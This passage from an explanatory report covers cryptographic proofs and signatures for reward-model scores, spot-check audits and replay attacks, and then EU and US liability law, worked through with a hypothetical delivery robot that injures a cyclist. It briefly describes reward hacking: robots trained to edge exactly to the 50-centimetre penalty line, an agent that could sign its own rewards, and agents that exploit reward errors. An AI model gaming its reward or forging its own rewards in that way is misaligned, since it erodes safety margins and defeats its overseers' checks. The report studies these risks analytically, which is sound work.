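| 1 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | 6.9 s | 55.4 s | 94.3 s |
| 3 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 5.6 s | 94.3 s | 122.9 s |
| 8 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 11.1 s | 154.6 s | 206.1 s |

Checking a finished proof took between 1.94 and 5.11 seconds.

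The identifiers turned out to be essential. Liao and colleagues used two very small models to test their method and an ordinary proof of the calculation against eight kinds of tampering. Their method rejected all eight. The ordinary proof accepted six, and it still passed after they attached it to a different request or to a different model's commitment.

Proving a score can slightly change it, because the proof uses whole numbers and the original model does not. The original model and the whole-number version gave the higher score to the same answer in 93.5 to 99 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the length of the text. The proof also starts from the numbers that represent the text inside the model, so it does not establish that these numbers came from the text the customer sent.

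The proof cannot show that the reward model is accurate, and Liao and colleagues do not claim that it does. Robometer gave high scores to a robot arm that opened the wrong drawer, and such a proof would have confirmed only that Robometer produced those scores.

### Audits and live training

A three-minute wait for a proof is acceptable for a payment, but training requires many rewards quickly. Suppose each training step uses 512 answers and a reward model with 3 billion parameters. At 122.9 seconds per answer, one machine would need about 17.5 hours to prove the scores for a single step. For a run of 1,410 steps, the length of Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, it would need almost three years. Using more machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

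Liao and colleagues suggest returning the score immediately for provisional use and requiring the proof before anything important depends on it. This suits a marketplace that pays at the end of the week. A lab could also train on provisional scores, but it would have to discard any training that relied on a score whose proof later failed.

An auditor does not need a proof of every score. Suppose a provider has fixed a million scores in advance and the auditor then demands proofs of 300 chosen at random. If 1 percent of the scores are false, the chance of catching at least one is

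1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

One machine could produce the 300 proofs in about 10 hours, and the auditor could check them in about 20 minutes.

Spot checks are much weaker against an attacker who changes only a few rewards. The attacker who steered a news site's algorithm needed to change at most 126 rewards in a million, and 300 random checks would have about a 4 percent chance of finding one. Signatures suit that problem better because every reward can be signed with little computation. They would stop an attacker who can alter the data between two systems but cannot use the signing key.

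### Keys, replays and old signatures

A signature is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the private key. An agent that could use the key could sign its own rewards, so Ghosh put the signer out of the agent's reach. This can protect a lab from its agent, but the lab that runs the environment also generates the keys and could sign an invented record. An auditor who distrusted the lab would need an independent party to run the signer. Similarly, if the LIBOR banks had signed their submissions, the signatures would have proved which bank sent each figure, but not whether the figure was honest.

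Withdrawing trust from a key can be difficult. A certificate links a public key to its owner or device. After Horshack's discovery, Nikon said it would revoke every certificate it had issued for its image-signing feature, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But heise online's *Photo news* reported that some checking websites still accepted the false images. Revocation works only if the people and programs checking signatures also check whether the certificate is still valid.

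A signature also remains valid after the data goes out of date, which allows replay attacks. For example, after a token's price has fallen, a borrower might present yesterday's signed price and borrow more than the collateral is now worth. A recipient can guard against this by requiring a recent timestamp, a number that increases with each reading, or a nonce. *SensorGuard-RV* uses a value that changes whenever the device restarts, so nobody can pass off packets recorded before the restart as new ones.

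A supplier can also mislead with genuine, recent readings by choosing which ones to send. If it takes ten signed readings of the same quantity and submits only the highest, it will tend to overstate the true value. Numbering the readings would reveal gaps in the sequence, provided the recipient insists on seeing all of them.

Signatures can become less reliable with age. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. A future break would matter little for a reward that a system checks within seconds and then discards, but more for records that a company keeps for years in case of a dispute, because anyone who could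 forge the old signatures could create a backdated false record. A company can reduce this risk by having an independent party sign and date its archive under the newer standards while the old signatures are still reliable.

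## Who is responsible when a measurement causes harm

A signed record can show which device produced a bad reading, but someone must still decide who pays for the resulting harm. That decision is hard when several companies each handled part of the measurement, as a hypothetical accident illustrates.

### A robot in the cycle lane

A courier company delivers meals with small wheeled robots that travel along a footpath beside a cycle lane. Each robot calculates its position from satellite signals and a correction feed, which reduces the error from metres to centimetres. The company that sells the feed calculates the corrections from ground stations that another firm operates. The robots' manufacturer chose this feed and used it to steer and train them. The training reward rose with speed and fell sharply whenever a robot's measured position was less than 50 centimetres from the cycle lane.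 The robots could pass pedestrians most quickly close to the lane, so they learned to travel exactly 50 centimetres from it.

Then a receiver at one ground station develops a fault that shifts every corrected position by another 5 centimetres each week. After 14 weeks the error is 70 centimetres. A robot that measures itself as 50 centimetres inside the footpath is really 20 centimetres inside the cycle lane, where a cyclist hits it and breaks her wrist. The robot's records show no violations, because its score is based on the same position feed it uses to steer.

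The station operator runs the instrument, and the feed company supplies the data. The manufacturer is the developer who chose the feed, and the courier company is the deployer, the business that uses the system. Some accidents also involve a manipulator, who falsifies the measurement. One company can have several of these roles. Amazon measures and operates its own Robin robots, and the LIBOR banks manipulated the data they supplied.

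### Five grounds for responsibility

Lawyers and philosophers hold parties responsible for several reasons, which often apply to different parties. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses three of them, control, foreseeability and benefit, to divide duties among the companies that build, adapt and use AI models. A promise is a fourth. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi added a fifth in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that whoever could avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost.

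| Ground | Who is responsible | In the cyclist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Whoever could change the reading or its use | The station operator for the reading, the manufacturer for the robot's reliance on it |
| Foreseeability | Whoever could have expected such harm | Mainly the manufacturer |
| Benefit | Whoever profits from the activity | The courier company and the manufacturer |
| Promise | Whoever guaranteed the accuracy | Possibly nobody |
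| Cheapest prevention | Whoever could have avoided the harm at least cost | Probably the feed company |

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Nobody predicted that this receiver would fail in this way, but any engineer who has worked with sensors expects some of them to drift. The manufacturer also knew that cyclists would be half a metre away, which the station operator had no reason to know.

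Which precaution saves the most money can also depend on how broadly the cause of an accident is described. Suppose accidents from station faults would cost €60,000 a year on average. The feed company could catch the faults by comparing neighbouring stations, at €20,000 a year, or the manufacturer could have each robot check the painted line with a camera, at €45,000. The comparison would save a net €40,000 and the camera only €15,000. But the camera would also catch outdated maps and false satellite signals. If those cause another €40,000 of harm a year, the camera would save €55,000, more than the comparison. A court that considers only the accident before it may therefore put the cost on the wrong party.

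A promise is the clearest ground for holding someone responsible, but people outside a contract rarely receive one. Météo-France, which complained to the police about its airport sensor in Paris, controlled the thermometer but had promised gamblers nothing. Polymarket had chosen to settle bets on the sensor's reading. The lack of a promise can even help an alleged manipulator, as it did when a judge acquitted Avraham Eisenberg of wire fraud at Mango Markets.

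### Can responsibility fall between the parties?

Each company in the robot case has a reasonable excuse. The station operator sold readings and never heard of the robots. The feed company told its customers not to rely on the feed for safety. The manufacturer tested the robots with a feed that was accurate at the time, and the courier company followed the manual. When many people contribute to a bad outcome, none of them may have done enough to deserve the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands.

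Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody it would be fair to blame for what a learning machine does. Such a machine can acquire behaviour from experience that its maker could not predict and its operator cannot control, and people are normally responsible only for what they can control.

One reply is that the maker could predict that the machine would learn something unforeseen, and is responsible for taking that risk. This is convincing for the robot, because its reward gave it an incentive to travel as close to the cycle lane as the score allowed, so training used up the safety margin that might have absorbed the error. The maker could have predicted this without foreseeing the exact route. The reply is weaker for behaviour like the switch to Chinese in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, which few engineers would have expected.

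In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard replies that responsibility takes several forms. People can demand an explanation from a company and insist that it change its methods, even if no individual there deserves blame.

A third legal answer is strict liability, which makes a company pay for certain harms whether or not it was careless. This determines who compensates the cyclist but doesn't answer Matthias's question about blame. If all four companies took reasonable care, perhaps nobody is to blame, as in many ordinary accidents. In measurement chains, the more practical gaps come from contracts that shift losses and laws that cover only some kinds of harm.

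### Europe's new product liability rules

The cyclist's best claim would come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers a robot first sold on December 5. In May 2026, the EU corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on the 9th under neither directive. The new directive works through national laws, which member states must bring into force by December 9.

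Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Software now counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. According to the directive's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, such as a learning system, should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

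Data is harder to classify. The European Union states in the recitals that information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book or a media file. But a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions is a "related service". The recitals' example is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Such a service counts as a component if the manufacturer supplied it or agreed to its connection. The correction feed fits this description closely. A map file downloaded once might count as mere information, even if it contained the same error and caused the robot to hit the cyclist.

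Because the feed is a component, the manufacturer is liable if a defect in it makes the robot unsafe. The feed company can also be liable, and the cyclist can claim the full amount from either. The feed company has a defence if the fault lay in the robot's design. For example, if the company had advertised an accuracy of one metre, an error of 70 centimetres would be within its specification, and the manufacturer's mistake would have been to leave a margin of only 50 centimetres. The station operator is one step further removed from the robot, and it is unclear whether its readings would count as a component.

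A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, so it might argue that the feed was accurate when it sold the robot. This defence is not available when the defect comes from software or a related service within the manufacturer's control. The exception matters a great deal for measurements because drift tends to appear after the sale.

The cyclist would struggle to prove a drift of 5 centimetres a week by herself. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The recitals list machine learning as one source of such complexity. A defendant can rebut all these presumptions, so a manufacturer with good position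 records is much better placed than one without them.

The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to property or data, except property used only for work and data used for work. The cyclist can recover wages she loses because of her wrist, since that loss results from an injury. A restaurant that loses orders when the courier company withdraws its robots gets nothing, because its loss is purely financial. For the same reason, the directive would not have helped Unity recover the revenue it lost after taking in bad data. Most of the harm from bad measurements in advertising, benchmarks and automated lending is also purely financial, so the people and companies who suffer it have to rely on contracts, financial regulation or national law.

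### The AI Act's duties and their dates

Product liability applies after somebody gets hurt. The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before then, and authorities enforce them with fines. Most of the relevant duties concern high-risk systems, such as AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, and their makers to state the level of accuracy in the instructions. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including faults in their surroundings, and the article mentions redundancy as one way to achieve this. Where appropriate, makers must guard against data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the robustness and cybersecurity duties together as requiring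 resilience against disruptions to performance.

An agent that learns to exploit errors in its own reward does not fit neatly into these duties. The cybersecurity rules concern unauthorised third parties, and the agent is not one. A separate rule on feedback loops comes closer, because it requires makers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs. But it covers only systems that keep learning after release, so it would not cover a robot that finished its training in the factory. The general duties of accuracy and robustness would still apply, and they are probably the better basis for requiring a manufacturer to test the agent's reward.

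The Act also covers companies that supply inputs to high-risk systems, not only the operators of those systems (CERRE, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, 2026). Under *Article 25* (European Commission), the maker of a high-risk system and a supplier of its components or services must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. The accompanying explanation in *Recital 88* (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) mentions components used in training and retraining, so a feed that determines a robot's reward probably qualifies. However, the article does not require the feed to be accurate.

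None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product. The regulation also made breaches of the supplier-agreement rule punishable by fines, but it refers to the obligations of "providers and operators", so it is somewhat unclear whether authorities could fine a company that only supplies data.

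Delivery robots are a special case because they probably count as machinery, which the Omnibus took out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the EU will put the technical requirements for safety-related AI into its machinery law instead. The European Commission must write these requirements so that they apply by August 2, 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's duties on accuracy, robustness, quality management, record-keeping and incident reports. The list of duties to carry over does not include the articles on supplier agreements and deployers. Unless the Commission adds something similar, the manufacturer and the feed company may never have to sign the agreement that the AI Act requires for other high-risk products.

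### Rules for people who publish a measurement

Financial benchmark law differs from both of these regimes because it regulates the people who produce the number. After the LIBOR scandal, IOSCO, an international association of securities regulators, issued its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013). The 19 principles are addressed to the administrators who calculate benchmarks and the submitters who supply the data. According to IOSCO's summary, they cover conflicts of interest, benchmark quality and the information administrators should give about their methods. As Mondaq's *IOSCO Consultation Report on Financial Benchmarks* noted of an earlier draft, the principles do not bind anybody directly.

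The EU turned similar ideas into law in 2016 with the Benchmarks Regulation, which requires a benchmark's administrator to have an oversight function, rules on conflicts of interest and input data, and a procedure for reporting infringements. If the benchmark relies on contributors, the administrator also needs a code of conduct setting out their responsibilities. Banks and other supervised firms that contribute data must have their own controls to keep their interests from affecting it. A trader's email asking for a higher rate would breach such controls even if the final figure was defensible, which avoids much of the difficulty that led courts to quash the LIBOR convictions.

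These duties now cover far fewer benchmarks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025) concluded that the duties burdened small administrators disproportionately. Since January 2026, most of the rules have applied only to critical and significant benchmarks and to two kinds of climate benchmark. A benchmark normally becomes significant when contracts and funds worth €50 billion use it, though authorities can designate a smaller one if a country depends on it heavily. Some commodity benchmarks based on contributed data also remain covered, according to the text reproduced by EU Monitor. A price feed for an obscure token like the one at Mango Markets would fall far below the threshold, and a location feed is not a financial benchmark.

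The threshold makes sense if the aim is to protect the financial system, but it is a poor guide to how easily someone can manipulate a measurement. As the lending contract examples showed, thinly traded assets are the cheapest to manipulate.

### Suppliers that promise nothing

Outside finance, data suppliers can usually decide by contract how much to promise, and many promise nothing. The Open Database License, under which OpenStreetMap distributes its maps, provides the data "as is" and disclaims any implied warranty of "accuracy or completeness". It also excludes liability to anyone for losses from using the data, as far as the law allows. These terms are reasonable for a free map that volunteers maintain, but professional bodies use similar ones. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disclaims "any warranties of accuracy, merchantability or fitness for a particular purpose" in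 its *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024), which summarizes the new rules.

Such terms cannot take away the cyclist's claim. She never agreed to them, and the directive prohibits contracts from limiting what a liable company owes an injured person. The terms can still determine which company bears the loss in the end. Suppose the manufacturer pays her €40,000 and then tries to recover it from the feed company, whose contract limits its liability to the €5,000 that the manufacturer paid in fees. If national law upholds the limit, the manufacturer bears the other €35,000, even though the loss began with someone else's receiver. The directive explicitly allows one such arrangement, in which a manufacturer gives up its right to recover from a small software company.

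A manufacturer that expects to be held responsible has good reason to add a camera. But a feed company protected by its contract has less reason to compare its stations, even if it could do so more cheaply than anyone else.

The United States has no general federal law on product liability, and state courts have made their own distinction between products and information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after using a published guide to choose wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that the contents of the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass.

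Earlier cases had treated such charts as products. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court upheld a verdict against the publisher Jeppesen after a cargo plane crashed in Alaska. Jeppesen argued that its chart only reproduced the government's approach procedure, but the court held that it could still be strictly liable for the defective chart. A location feed that steers a robot resembles a chart more than a mushroom guide, so the feed company might be liable in some states even if its readings came from someone else. But no settled rule extends these cases to live data.

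American courts generally enforce disclaimers between businesses, and most do not allow people to recover purely financial losses through product liability. Under both American and European law, therefore, whether a company can recover money it lost because of a bad feed often depends on the contract.

### The accident with one fact changed

On the original facts, the manufacturer of a robot sold after the new directive takes effect would very probably have to pay the cyclist. People are entitled to expect a delivery robot to stay out of a cycle lane. Under the recitals, a product can also be defective if losing its internet connection makes it unsafe. Relying on a drifting feed is an even more serious problem, because the robot has no indication that anything is wrong. The feed company would probably be liable too. The courier company would not be liable unless the cyclist could show under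 national law that it had been careless.

Suppose the feed company discovered the drift in week 6, when the error was 30 centimetres, and told nobody because it was negotiating a large contract. The cyclist's claim under the directive hardly changes, since she never had to prove fault. But she can now also sue the feed company for negligence, and the manufacturer has a much better chance of recovering its money, because many legal systems refuse to enforce a disclaimer of liability for deliberate or grossly negligent conduct. An American jury might add punitive damages. Proving what the company knew would be difficult. As with LIBOR, the best evidence would probably be internal messages.

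If the manufacturer knew about the fault and the feed company did not, the feed company's position depends on whether its checks should have caught it. The feed company would still be liable to the cyclist, but a court dividing the loss between the two companies would probably give the manufacturer the larger share.

In a spoofing attack, the feed is accurate but somebody broadcasts false satellite signals beside the footpath. Whoever does this is the most blameworthy person in any version of the case, but may be impossible to find. The feed company is not responsible, because nothing was wrong with its corrections. Signing them would not have helped, since the false signals reached the robot by another route.

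Under the directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective, and the recitals give the exploitation of a cybersecurity weakness as an example. The dispute would be about how much resistance to attack people are entitled to expect. Spoofing takes only inexpensive radio equipment, so a robot with no second way of checking its position would probably count as defective. If the robot also had a camera and the attacker had repainted the line, a court might find that the robot was as safe as anyone could expect. The cyclist would then have a claim only against the attacker, unless her country runs a compensation scheme for such cases. In the United States, the manufacturer could argue that the crime broke the chain of causation, but that argument tends to fail when the crime was foreseeable.

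Suppose the feed company announces the fault in week 10 and the manufacturer emails the courier company to stop using the robots, but the courier company keeps using them because it is a busy weekend. Most people would blame the courier company, and it would probably be liable for negligence under national law. But a business that only uses a product is not liable under the directive, so the manufacturer may still have to pay the cyclist first and then try to recover the money from the courier company. According to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and the courier company's failure to act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the cyclist.

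The manufacturer would have a better defence if it had sent a software update that would have stopped the robots and the courier company had refused to install it. A manufacturer is not responsible for a missing safety update if it could not control whether the update was installed. This defence would not help if the robot was already defective when sold, for example because it had no second position check.

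The European Commission's *Article 26* would make the courier company's duty explicit for high-risk systems in general. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. The article doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it is one of the two that the Omnibus did not carry over to machinery.

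Suppose, finally, that the courier company replaced the manufacturer's feed with a cheaper one, through a connection that the robot's software allowed. Allowing a connection does not count as consenting to it, so the new feed is outside the manufacturer's control and the manufacturer is not liable for it as a component. The new feed's supplier is also hard to hold liable. When someone adds a component without the manufacturer's consent, the component's maker is liable only if the component is a product in its own right, and a data service is not.

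The courier company might be liable in the manufacturer's place, because anyone who substantially modifies a product becomes liable as its manufacturer. Retraining the robots on the new feed would strengthen the case that the company had done so. But a modification is substantial only if it increases the risk, or changes the hazard, in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. If that assessment had already considered other feeds, the company would not count as a manufacturer, and the cyclist would have to prove that the robot itself was defective or that somebody had been careless.
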